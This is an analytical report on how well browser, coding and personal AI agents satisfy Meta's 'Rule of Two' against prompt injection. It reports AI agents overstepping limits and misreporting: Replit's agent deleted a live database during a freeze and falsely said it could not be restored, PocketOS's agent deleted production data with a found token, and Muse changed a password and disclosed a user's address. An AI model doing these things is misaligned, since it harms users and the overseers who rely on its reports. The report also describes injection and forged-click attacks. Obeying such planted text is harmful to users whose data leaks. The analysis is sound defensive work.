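In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security published a way to make Claude in Chrome act without giving it any planted text to read. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of the extension and confirmed the flaw.

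In April, another security company, LayerX, found that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. Other browser extensions can run scripts there if the user has given them permission. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, with prompts it had written. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

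Claude's browser extension starts each task when a button is clicked. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced the click, but the extension didn't check, so another extension could forge a click and start a task. In what was then the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. With approvals switched off, the task ran silently, and Manifold rated it 9.6. Manifold demonstrated that a forged click could start a task, but The Hacker News doesn't describe any further step that would send the user's mail to an attacker.

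Anthropic closed Manifold's report in May, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The code was unchanged eight releases later, and Anthropic had not released a patch as of 14 July. Its later announcement of general availability discusses hostile web content at length but not forged clicks.

Property [A] doesn't cover this attack because the prompt that reaches the model is Anthropic's own. A filter has no hostile text to remove, and the model has none to refuse. An agent that read only trustworthy pages would satisfy the Rule of Two as [BC], but a forged click could still start it on a task. The Hacker News reports that Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but LayerX's term for the earlier flaw, "confused deputy", fits better because the attacker supplies no instructions. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*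 (2026) explains that Anthropic's fix had changed which requests an outsider could make without changing who could make them.

The remedy is to reject clicks that no person made. A classifier like the one in Auto mode would probably not help, because it compares Claude's actions with the user's request. The extension has mistaken the forged task for that request, so reading Gmail would match it. An attacker who had also sent the user a malicious email could perhaps use the forged click to choose when Claude reads it, which would lead to a conventional prompt injection.

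Limits on the other two properties still work. An attacker who forges a click gains nothing from an agent with no access to the user's accounts, and little from one that can't send anything out. Of the three ways to comply with Meta's rule, only giving up [A] assumes that attacks come through the text.

### Which browser agents comply

The table applies Meta's rule to each product as its maker described it in the second half of 2026.

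| Agent and setting | What limits it | Default or choice | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research assistant | No [B] beyond the prompt | Built in | Complies as [AC] |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode, personal account | Very little [C] | Choice | Complies as [AB] |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, no sign-ins or connected apps | No [B] beyond the prompt | Default until the user adds one | Complies as [AC] |
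| ChatGPT's cloud browser, signed in | Approval of sites and major actions | Default | Complies only through approvals |
| Chrome's auto browse | Site limits, a second model and approvals | Default | Complies only through approvals |
| Claude in Chrome, Manual | Approval of actions or of a plan | Choice in the Cowork panel | Complies only through approvals |
| Claude in Chrome, Auto | A classifier | Default in the Cowork panel | Does not comply on a strict reading |
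| Claude in Chrome, Skip | A few prohibited actions | Choice | Does not comply |

The verdict on the agents that depend on approvals is generous. It assumes that users read what they approve, and these products require approval for only some steps. Chrome always asks the user for approval on a fixed list of sensitive sites, but in many other cases a model has to recognize that an action is important enough to ask about. Users who approve a plan in Claude's Manual mode do so before the agent has read the pages that might hijack it.

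Auto mode is the hardest to place in the table. Anthropic reports almost no successful attacks in its own tests with the classifier running, but when Meta wrote the rule, it only hoped that a second model could one day replace human approval. Readers who consider Anthropic's classifier reliable enough can move Auto mode up a row.

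## Coding agents, and the harm two properties can still do

Most browser agents need untrusted text to be useful, but Meta's example of a coding agent doesn't. The "High-Velocity Internal Coder" solves engineering problems by writing and running code across a company's own infrastructure. It can access some production systems, the live systems the business runs on [B], and change them [C]. Human approval would add protection, but Meta wants this agent to work at scale with few interruptions, so its designers have to keep untrusted text away from it [A].

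### Filtering by author

Meta calls its filter "author-lineage" and doesn't explain it further. Presumably a program checks who wrote each file, ticket or message before adding it to the context window, and holds it back unless the company trusts every author. The word "lineage" suggests that the program also tracks where the text came from, since an employee's file may contain paragraphs copied from elsewhere.

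Such a filter will hold back some harmless material, like a supplier's manual or an old script with no recorded author. Meta has people review these false positives and release the data to the agent. One review can serve many sessions, so this takes much less attention than approving every action. But the reviewer has to notice any injection in a document that may be long, and nobody reviews texts the filter wrongly lets through.

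Bargury thought filtering code this way "sounds very difficult" and pointed out that most commits aren't signed. A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Git takes the author's name and email address from settings on the programmer's computer, so anyone can enter someone else's. A cryptographic signature ties the commit to a key that only its owner should have.

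The objection is weaker inside a single company, because the server that stores the code can require a login and record which account uploaded each change. But an employee may upload a patch that a stranger wrote, and a signature proves only who signed the text, not where it came from. Another agent may have written the code under an employee's account after reading the web. The filter could work at a company that controls how outside text gets in, but on an open-source project that takes contributions from strangers, it would hold back much of what the agent is supposed to work on.

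### What the agent has to do without

Most programs depend on packages, code that other people publish for reuse. A package's code, instructions and error messages are text from outsiders, and so is most public documentation. The internal coder can't read any of this until someone has vetted it. It also misses bug reports from customers, who may be the only people to have seen the bug.

Production systems also contain text written by outsiders, in logs as well as customer databases. A log may record what a visitor typed into a search box, so an agent that reads it to investigate a failed order could encounter a prompt injection. The filter has to cover the data in these systems as well as the code. This may be the hardest part of Meta's design, because the agent needs production access to solve meaningful problems.

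A company can recover some of what the agent loses. It can keep checked copies of public packages on its own server, and GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) mentions that administrators can give their coding agents access to such an internal registry. An employee can also rewrite a customer's bug report in their own words, which should remove any instructions hidden in it. But both measures take up employees' time, which the agent was supposed to save.

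OpenAI mainly restricts [C] when its own staff use Codex. It allows Codex to contact expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex can still read text written by outsiders, but it fetches web pages only from OpenAI's stored copies. OpenAI's published configuration also sends eligible approval requests to a second model, whereas Meta still preferred that a person review them.

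### A stranger's pull request

Suppose an open-source project has an agent review pull requests, and its repository holds a deploy credential, a secret key that an automated job uses to install new versions on the live server. When a stranger proposes a fix, the agent has to read the stranger's code and description, and if it runs the project's tests, it also runs that code. The task therefore requires [A], so the maintainers have to remove the agent's access to either the credential or the network.

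If the maintainers cut the agent's network access but let it keep the credential, it can't download the packages that the tests need. It still has to deliver its review, and a hijacked agent could write the credential into a public comment. To prevent that, the maintainers would have to send the review to a private screen that loads nothing from outside.

Taking away the deployment credential is better. The agent can still install packages, run the tests and post its comments, but it has no credential for an attacker to steal. It doesn't need one, because a separate job can deploy the change after a maintainer accepts it. The maintainers must also deny the agent permission to merge changes, since an attacker who can merge through the agent can choose what gets deployed without having the credential.

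This leaves an [AC] agent, which can still do harm. A hijacked reviewer could praise malicious code, and if a maintainer trusts the review and merges the code, the deploy job will install it on the live server, which the agent never had access to. An [AC] agent that writes code could also slip a vulnerability into a program that someone else later runs. Because such harm is possible, Willison objected to labeling this combination "safe". A hijacked agent could also close honest contributors' requests or post spam under the project's name.

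Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, has some protection against this. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with write access to the repository can assign it work. The agent can't push to the main branch, and whoever requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request. If the project requires approval, it therefore has to come from a second person, though they may not read the code carefully.

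### What current tools cut by default

A sandbox can block an agent's access to files or the network without relying on the model, because the operating system enforces the limits. Anthropic explains that a coding agent needs both limits. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys it finds on the computer. Without a file limit, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

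According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands without network access by default. On a programmer's own computer, it can write only to the project's folder and temporary folders, and it asks before exceeding these limits. The cloud version installs packages during a setup phase, which has network access and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts work. A malicious package could still steal the secrets during setup, but that attack doesn't need a language model. Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted, so the agent still has property [A].

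Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a sandbox, but it is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can write only to the working folder and a temporary one, and the list of permitted websites starts empty. Commands can still read most of the computer, including files containing passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access to those files. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the same computer run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user has to approve the retry, and a strict setting prevents it.

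Claude Code can also let commands use a credential without seeing it. The command gets a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value when a request goes to an approved site. This can prevent theft of the credential, but a hijacked agent could still do anything the credential allows at that site. It would be poor protection for a deploy credential, because the attacker could have the agent deploy something.

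GitHub puts Copilot's cloud agent behind a firewall by default, partly to keep malicious instructions from making it leak code. The firewall allows access to a recommended list of sites, which administrators can change. The sites need to be chosen carefully, because data can leak through any permitted site that passes it on to outsiders, as Teams and Bing did for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### The Cline incident

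An agent with few permissions of its own may still be able to reach a sensitive system through another program. Cline is an open-source coding tool with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an agent running Claude to sort issues filed in their public GitHub repository. As the security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing an issue. The agent could run shell commands and browse the web, and the issue's title went straight into its prompt.

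According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent's GitHub permissions allowed it only to read the repository and write to issues. Khan found that the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. Apart from that key, a reviewer would have seen an [AC] agent working on a public repository.

But the job that ran the agent shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The cache stored downloaded packages so later jobs didn't have to fetch them again. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could replace these packages with altered ones. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

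Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the repository. His issue title resembled an error message and told the agent to install a helper package. Claude installed it in every attempt. The package ran code during installation, before the model could inspect it.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several times to get a reply, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which programmers install packages, and told Khan two days later that it had revoked all the credentials. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool.

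The only change in that version was that it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours, and Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, put the number of downloads at about 4,000. Cline called the addition benign, but users hadn't asked for it and might disagree. An attacker could also have used the same token to deliver malware.

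Nobody has proved that the thief got in through an issue title. Khan saw signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February and thought the agent was the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. Cline describes how the attack could have worked but says only that the token was compromised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also treats entry through the issue title as reported rather than established.

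Even so, the flaw shows how an agent can gain [B] indirectly. The cache was a sensitive system by Ayzenberg's definition, because the publishing job trusted its contents, so the agent had all three properties from the start. The agent's developers could have noticed this only by checking which other programs used the data it could write. The maintainers in the pull-request example should make the same check, because removing the credential from the review job achieves little if that job shares a cache with the deploy job.

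Khan recommended giving such an agent no shell or file-writing tools, and not using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Cline removed the caches from those jobs and said it was working on a safer design for any future agent of this kind.

### Deletions without an attacker

An agent can also destroy data without being attacked. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database, even though he had imposed a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

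When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored his instructions. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent could still change the database during Lemkin's freeze, so the freeze evidently didn't block its access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its recovery system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

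In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It did this with an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the volume held the production data. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

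The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that the company has since recovered the data.

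Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Neither is a neutral witness, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product. But they agree that the token gave far more access than the work required, which violates the principle of least privilege.

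The PocketOS agent was working on a task in staging, but the token gave it access to production. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Developers deciding whether an agent has [B] should therefore count every key it can read. A network sandbox might have blocked the deletion or required approval, but only if Railway wasn't already on the list of permitted sites.

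Neither account mentions hostile text, and an agent that reads only trusted text complies with the Rule of Two as [BC]. The loss at PocketOS resulted partly from a mistake and partly from excessive privileges, neither of which Meta's rule covers.

### Which coding agents pass

Under a literal reading of Meta's definitions, almost every coding agent in ordinary use would break the Rule of Two. Meta counts source code as [B] and any change as [C], so an agent that reads a public package and then edits a private program has all three properties. It is more practical to treat edits inside a sandbox as a draft, provided a person reviews them before the code is used elsewhere. The table follows this reading and assumes users haven't connected other tools.

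| Agent and setting | What limits it | Under the Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal coder | A filter on authorship | Complies as [BC] if the filter works |
| Codex, default settings | No network access for commands | Complies as [AB] if a person reviews the code |
| Copilot's cloud agent, default settings, private repository | A firewall and limits on what it can push | Complies as [AB] if a person reviews the code and no permitted site leaks data |
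| Claude Code, Manual mode, sandbox off | Approval of actions | Complies only through approvals |
| Claude Code, auto mode, sandbox off | A classifier | Does not comply on a strict reading |
| Cline's issue agent | Few GitHub permissions | Did not comply |
| The Replit and PocketOS agents | Written instructions | Complied as [BC] if they read only trusted text |

The result for Claude Code's Manual mode is weaker when users tire of reading requests. The result for Codex also changes if a user turns on network access and lets it run without approvals.

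An agent can comply with the Rule of Two and still be unsafe. The Replit and PocketOS agents may both have complied when they deleted live databases. Breaking the rule isn't always dangerous, either, since someone could run Claude Code in auto mode on a hobby game, on a computer with no valuable data or keys, and lose little if an attacker hijacked the agent.

The Rule of Two also doesn't consider whether damage can be reversed. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface that the PocketOS agent used carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the same delay there. That delay would have allowed Crane to cancel the deletion, whether the agent had made a mistake or an attacker had hijacked it.

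## Personal agents that need all three properties: OpenClaw and Meta's Muse

Browser and coding agents can often do a useful part of their work with two of the three properties. That is much harder for a personal agent that answers mail, books trips and pays bills, because nearly every task combines messages from strangers [A], private accounts [B] and actions that affect other people [C]. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Meta's Muse both have all three. OpenClaw's users have to arrange their own supervision, while Meta built supervision into Muse. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, a little over ten months after publishing its rule, so Muse is a good test of what the company accepts as an exception.

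### OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its user's computer, where it can work with files, mail and a shell, the interface for typing commands to the operating system. The unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool installed OpenClaw.

Suppose a user asks OpenClaw to go through their email and deal with any deliveries. One message is a forged courier notice with instructions to pack the folder of tax returns into an archive and upload it to an address for customs clearance. If the model follows the instructions, it needs no further access, because it can already read the folder and send the archive with one shell command.

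The shell makes [C] very hard to restrict. Email-Bot had one tool for sending mail, so a program could check each address. A shell can start any program on the computer, and many of those programs can open a network connection. Removing the mail tool would block only one of dozens of ways to send data out. Cutting off the network would block them all, but the agent couldn't fetch mail either.

Restrictions on such an agent are also fragile if they are stored on the same computer, because an agent with a shell on the user's machine could in principle edit them. Microsoft argues that an agent can bypass a control within its reach with one tool call, so controls belong outside the environment where the agent runs.

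A careful user could run OpenClaw on a spare computer with new, empty accounts, but that removes most of [B] and most of the reason for having a personal agent. The user could instead approve every command, but if the agent works overnight, it isn't safe to assume that the user can read shell commands or will be awake when the agent runs them.

In the *ClawSafety* tests, an agent accepted a false bank routing number planted in several of its sources. The tests suggest that access to more of the user's files, though it helps an agent check claims, also gives an attacker more places to plant false ones.

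OpenClaw therefore complies with the Rule of Two only while somebody supervises it, and Willison's advice would rule it out altogether. OpenClaw's users evidently think the convenience is worth the risk.

### What Muse does

Meta describes Muse as an agent that takes on a person's goals and works on them by itself. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it can send email, book travel, open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. At launch, Meta offered it only to adults in the United States. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse reached Britain in November and can keep comparing products after the user closes the app.

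According to Meta's own documents, Muse has all three properties. Meta writes on its bug bounty page that a Muse agent "holds a user's most sensitive data and can act on their behalf" (quoted by Koebler, 2026, in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*), which covers [B] and [C]. For [A], Sheasha (2026), a Meta vice president, writes in the post *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the part of the system where the agent runs "is expected to process untrusted data".

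Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha writes that letting software run unattended with their inboxes, calendars and a shell "didn't always work out as planned". Churchill (2026), in *The agent was told to take the keys*, relays examples from the news site The Information. One employee connected a Gmail account and later found that the agent had changed the password on one of their accounts. In other internal tests, the agent sent an email nobody had asked for, and moved travel points into a hospitality account instead of completing a booking. As Churchill describes them, none of these cases involved an attacker.

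Sheasha doesn't mention the Rule of Two in his introduction or in his description of the machine the agent runs on. But Meta had already warned in its 2025 post that some highly sought-after uses would be difficult to fit into the rule, and gave the example of a background process in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective". A shopping agent that keeps working after the user closes the app is such a process.

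### How Meta contains the agent

Meta assumed that Muse might be under attack and designed it to limit the damage. Each user gets a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, which has a browser and stores whatever the user gives Muse. The agent works in a restricted part of this machine called the runtime cell. It may have administrator rights inside the cell, but in the rest of the machine it has only the few privileges of an ordinary user. The cell has its own file system, and Linux blocks certain actions inside it, such as inspecting other programs' memory or reconfiguring the network.

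The services that supervise the agent run outside the cell. Sheasha describes separate models and classifiers that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection. A credential store holds the user's passwords and tokens. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that the agent never holds a real token. A process called Sentinel inserts the token when a request crosses the network boundary. Sentinel also approves network access and any action in a connected service, and the agent can't override Sentinel.

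Because Sentinel sits outside the cell, an injection can't simply turn it off the way it might change the settings of an agent on the user's own computer. This position also helps because Muse can write its own connectors to new services. A review based on a list of Muse's tools at launch could have been out of date within days, but any new connector still has to send its requests through Sentinel.

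| Part of the design | What it protects | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine | Meta's systems and other users | Work with anything its own user has shared |
| Runtime cell | The credential store and the supervising services | Run commands and change files inside the cell |
| Inserting tokens outside the cell | Passwords and tokens | Use the connected accounts |
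| Classifiers | The model, against attacks they recognize | Follow an instruction they miss |
| Sentinel | Connected services and the network | Take any action that Sentinel or the user permits |

The virtual machine, the cell and the credential store do little to protect the user's own mail, because the agent has to read it to work. An attacker can't steal the token but may be able to get the agent to use it, as with the placeholder that Claude Code can use in place of a key. Keeping the mail private then depends on the classifiers, Sentinel and the user.

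Even the outer boundary had problems. Koebler reports that shortly before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws, at least one of which could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal databases. Work to fix them began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends", according to an internal post by Meta executives, so it probably continued after the launch. An anonymous Meta source called the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe. Koebler notes that a last-minute push like this isn't unusual before a large launch. The flaws mainly endangered Meta and other users, but an attacker who had hijacked somebody's agent could in principle have tried the same escape.

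Meta defends releasing Muse anyway by citing several layers of protection that should make mistakes rarer and less harmful, though Sheasha doesn't promise that there will be none. He points to the company's own use of the agent, automated attacks by other agents, and reports from outside researchers in a private bounty program. On launch day Meta opened the program to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

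That is a lot of money for an attack on one person, and it gives skilled researchers a good reason to report what they find. It fits with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which acknowledges that Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, is susceptible to prompt injection when it uses tools. But a bounty can't establish how often attacks succeed, because the number of reports depends on who looks and how hard they look.

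### Which actions wait for the user

Meta requires a separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. According to GeekRadar, one of the payment routes, through Stripe's wallet Link, uses a virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved. This form of approval is particularly good because the user sees one order at a time and the payment company enforces the limit whatever the agent does afterwards. The user still has to check the order, because one with the right price but the wrong shoe size looks plausible.

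The controls on email are less clear. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that Sentinel also halts money transfers and outgoing emails until the user confirms them on their own device. GeekRadar describes reading and sending mail as separate permissions, so a user can grant the first without the second. Both accounts can be true if a user who has permitted sending must still confirm each message. If the permission alone were enough, a hijacked agent could send private mail to an attacker without the user's confirmation.

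Sentinel sends the requests, so the hijacked model doesn't have to be the one describing the action to the user. This meets one condition for two-key control, provided Sentinel doesn't just pass on the agent's summary.

Muse can do much of its work without approval at each step. It can browse, compare delivery times and prepare an order while the app is closed. In a VentureBeat test, Columbus asked it to add a row to a Google spreadsheet, which took nine seconds. He doesn't mention an approval request, but one would have added little because he had asked for that exact change.

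Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a more troubling case. A man asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard but left angry and empty-handed because Muse had not told the man that anyone was coming.

The buyer apparently meant no harm, but an attacker could have had the same conversation. The agent had all three properties because it was reading a stranger's messages, knew a private address, and could reply. The user learned about the disclosure only afterwards. This is one person's story, and he may have given Muse broad permission to negotiate, but it is hard to call that conversation supervised.

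The table covers actions in a session where Muse has already read private data and text from strangers.

| Action | What supervises it | Under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | The user approves each purchase | Complies through approval |
| Sending an email | The user confirms it, according to Mathrubhumi | Complies if the user confirms every message |
| Browsing with the app closed | Sentinel and the classifiers | Complies only if they are reliable |
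| Writing to a connected spreadsheet | Sentinel and the classifiers, unless the user confirms it | Complies only if they are reliable |
| Messaging a Marketplace buyer | No effective check in the reported case | Did not comply in that case |

### Whether Sentinel is reliable validation

If Sentinel counts as "another reliable means of validation", Muse can work unattended and still comply with Meta's rule. Otherwise, Muse breaks the rule whenever it reads both private data and text from strangers and then acts without asking.

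The answer depends partly on what Sentinel is. Columbus describes it as a process on the host, outside the agent's cell, while Mathrubhumi calls it a secondary agent. If it is ordinary software that compares an address with a fixed list, it is the kind of control Meta already preferred in 2025. If it is a second model that judges whether an action looks right, it is what Meta's 2025 post calls an "oversight agent", which Meta still only hoped for at the time.

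Fixed checks work well for some of Muse's tasks. A program can confirm that a payment matches the approved amount or that a message goes to an approved contact. Fixed checks work less well for shopping, because comparing offers means opening sites that the user has never named. A web address can itself carry private data, so Sentinel would need to do more than confirm that a shop exists.

Fixed checks would not have helped much in the keyboard sale either. The agent was writing to the right buyer, on the right site, about the right item. Sellers often have to give buyers an address, and the agent's mistake was giving it at that point in the sale. A check that blocked all addresses would make the agent useless for arranging collections. To judge the message, a checker would need to know what the seller wanted, which the seller may never have said.

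The travel points example also shows that any list of sensitive actions can miss some. Moving points between accounts can make the user lose something of value, even though it isn't quite a purchase, a transfer of money or an email. The same is true of changing a password. Meta may well have covered both by the time of the launch, but users will keep connecting services with actions that Meta hasn't thought of.

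Churchill makes the best case for automatic checking, using a demonstration that the security company CrowdStrike gave on 1 September 2026. A Claude Code agent received a hidden instruction to steal the cloud credentials on its machine and tried to carry it out. CrowdStrike's product, which monitors tool calls, gave the agent's call a danger score of 90 and blocked it before any credentials left. It then caught twelve similar attempts by other agents. Churchill argues that a check outside the model works even after an injection has completely fooled the model.

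He is right about where the check belongs. But this was a vendor's stage demonstration, and the attack was easy to recognize because an agent that copies cloud credentials looks suspicious in almost any context. An attack that made an agent tell a buyer where to collect a keyboard would be harder to recognize. The count of attacks caught is also hard to interpret without the number missed.

By Meta's 2025 standard, then, Sentinel qualifies for decisions that software can make exactly. For decisions that need judgement about content, Meta would have to show that the checker is reliable, and how reliable. Until it does, the safer reading is that unattended work of this kind breaks the rule, though someone who trusts the newer classifiers could reasonably disagree, as with Claude in Chrome's Auto mode.

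### The flaws reported after the launch

The flaw most relevant to users' private data became public on 25 September. Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes an internal incident report that The Information had reviewed. Through the bounty program, an outside researcher had found a way for an attacker to access a user's dedicated virtual machine, including data such as emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact.

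Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. It did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. According to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026), Meta emphasized that an attack would typically require the user to respond to a prompt or click through a warning. That report adds little other evidence and mixes this flaw with others, so its version of Meta's reply deserves some caution.

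That answer, if Meta gave it, is odd, because Meta published its own rule with a caution about users who blindly confirm warnings. A more prominent warning will probably stop some people, but one click can still expose a whole mailbox. The flaw suggests that the user's consent was an important part of the defence. It doesn't show that Sentinel or the classifiers failed, because neither report says whether the attack used prompt injection.

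Another September flaw was in the Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. With the user's permission, the app can reach local files, messages, notes and calendars. According to Columbus, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that malware already running on the Mac could change a hidden setting, redirect Muse's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle used it to obtain the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta removed the setting within a day. A Meta executive stressed that the flaw couldn't be exploited remotely, but Wardle noted that an attacker could trick a user into pasting in a command that started the attack.

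As with the forged click in Claude in Chrome, the attacker takes the user's place and doesn't need to plant any text for the model. Giving up [A] wouldn't have prevented this attack. Requiring the user's approval might not have either, since an attacker who controls the agent as its user might be able to answer the approval requests too.

In late November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. An agent that opens unfamiliar shopping sites all day is bound to open a malicious page eventually.

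Some specialists would rather not use these agents. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but doesn't trust Muse or OpenAI's agent Dots with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that an attacker could exploit the agents, and that they could exceed their instructions even without an attack.

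### Whether people read what they approve

Meta's exception treats human approval as the standard form of supervision. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent accept about 93% of permission prompts. People often overstate how strongly this figure shows that users click without reading.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would accept 990, or 99%. A reviewer who accepts 930 might have refused all ten dangerous requests or none of them. We would expect a high acceptance rate if most requests are harmless, so to find out whether approval works, researchers have to look at how people respond to the dangerous requests.

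Anthropic's August 2026 test did that, and about 86% of the developers failed to stop the dangerous command. They presumably understood shell commands better than most Muse users would, but they may have cared less about a test environment than they would about their own computers. The figure also doesn't separate fatigue from misjudgement, which would require comparing responses to the same command early and late in a session. Either way, an approval step that fails this often is far from what most people would call reliable validation.

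Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026) argues that users who think carefully about approval requests at first start approving them by reflex within days, because they make the same judgement fifty times a day and have almost no way of knowing which request matters. This is an opinion on a company blog, without data, but it is consistent with Anthropic's result and with the behaviour of the users who chose "Always Allow" for GitHub's tools.

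The person who approves an action may also not be the one harmed if it goes wrong. Columbus notes that an employee can connect Muse to a work mailbox or give it a key to a company system. The employee gets a log of what the agent did, but Columbus found no equivalent for the company's security team. Some companies track connected apps through the usual sign-in permissions, but a key that an employee types in doesn't appear among them. The employee then supervises the agent's access to the company's data, possibly without the company knowing.

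### Fewer requests

People's poor supervision of agents is a reason to ask for their approval less often. Darinor recommends treating human attention as scarce, reserving it for the actions that could do the most damage and enforcing everything else in code. Microsoft likewise argues that the platform with the most approval gates isn't the safest.

In a simple model, a person is more likely to properly examine a hostile request if the agent makes fewer requests overall. Suppose the person has the patience to examine k requests properly each day, and the agent makes n. If the person picks which ones to examine at random, the chance of examining a single hostile request is k/n, or 1 if n is no larger than k. With k = 5, that chance is 10% for an agent that makes 50 requests a day and 100% for one that makes five.

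The model leaves out the attacker, who can choose which of the agent's actions to target. Cutting 50 approval requests to five lets 45 actions go ahead with no person involved, and a sensible attacker will aim for one of those. The reduction is safe only if software can keep those 45 actions from causing serious harm.

Meta's treatment of purchases passes this test. Purchases are fairly rare, each request has a definite product and price, and a virtual card can limit the agent to the amount the user approved. Messages are much harder. An agent that negotiates may send dozens a day, any of them could contain a private detail, and approving each one would bring the user back into the conversation they had delegated.

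Muse could ask for approval only before the first message to a new person, or before it reveals an address, phone number or anything taken from the user's mail. The keyboard seller would then have received one request, when it mattered. But Muse would have to recognize private details reliably even after the model has reworded them, and a user who sells things every week might soon approve these requests by reflex too.

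## Tool labels and data-flow tracking as ways to enforce the rules

Meta could design Sentinel's checks around Muse because it controls the whole product. Nobody has that control when a user connects a mail server from one company and a web search from another through MCP. Only the host, MCP's name for the program that runs the agent, is connected to all the tools. The host could apply either design rule automatically if it had information on what each tool can read and where each can send data.

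### The four hints in MCP

Since March 2025, a server has been able to describe each of its tools with four optional yes-or-no hints.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may delete or overwrite something | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
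| openWorldHint | The tool deals with people or systems outside | True |

The hints default to the worst case, but they don't match Meta's three properties. None of them marks sensitive data, so none covers [B]. A tool that looks up patients in a hospital database can have the same hints as a tool that returns the time, since both only read and neither interacts with outside systems.

The openWorldHint covers both reading web pages written by strangers [A] and sending mail to strangers [C]. The readOnlyHint doesn't rule out [C], because a tool that fetches web pages changes nothing but can still send private data out in the address it requests. A host can't tell from the hints whether such a tool is a harmless lookup or a way for an attacker to get data out.

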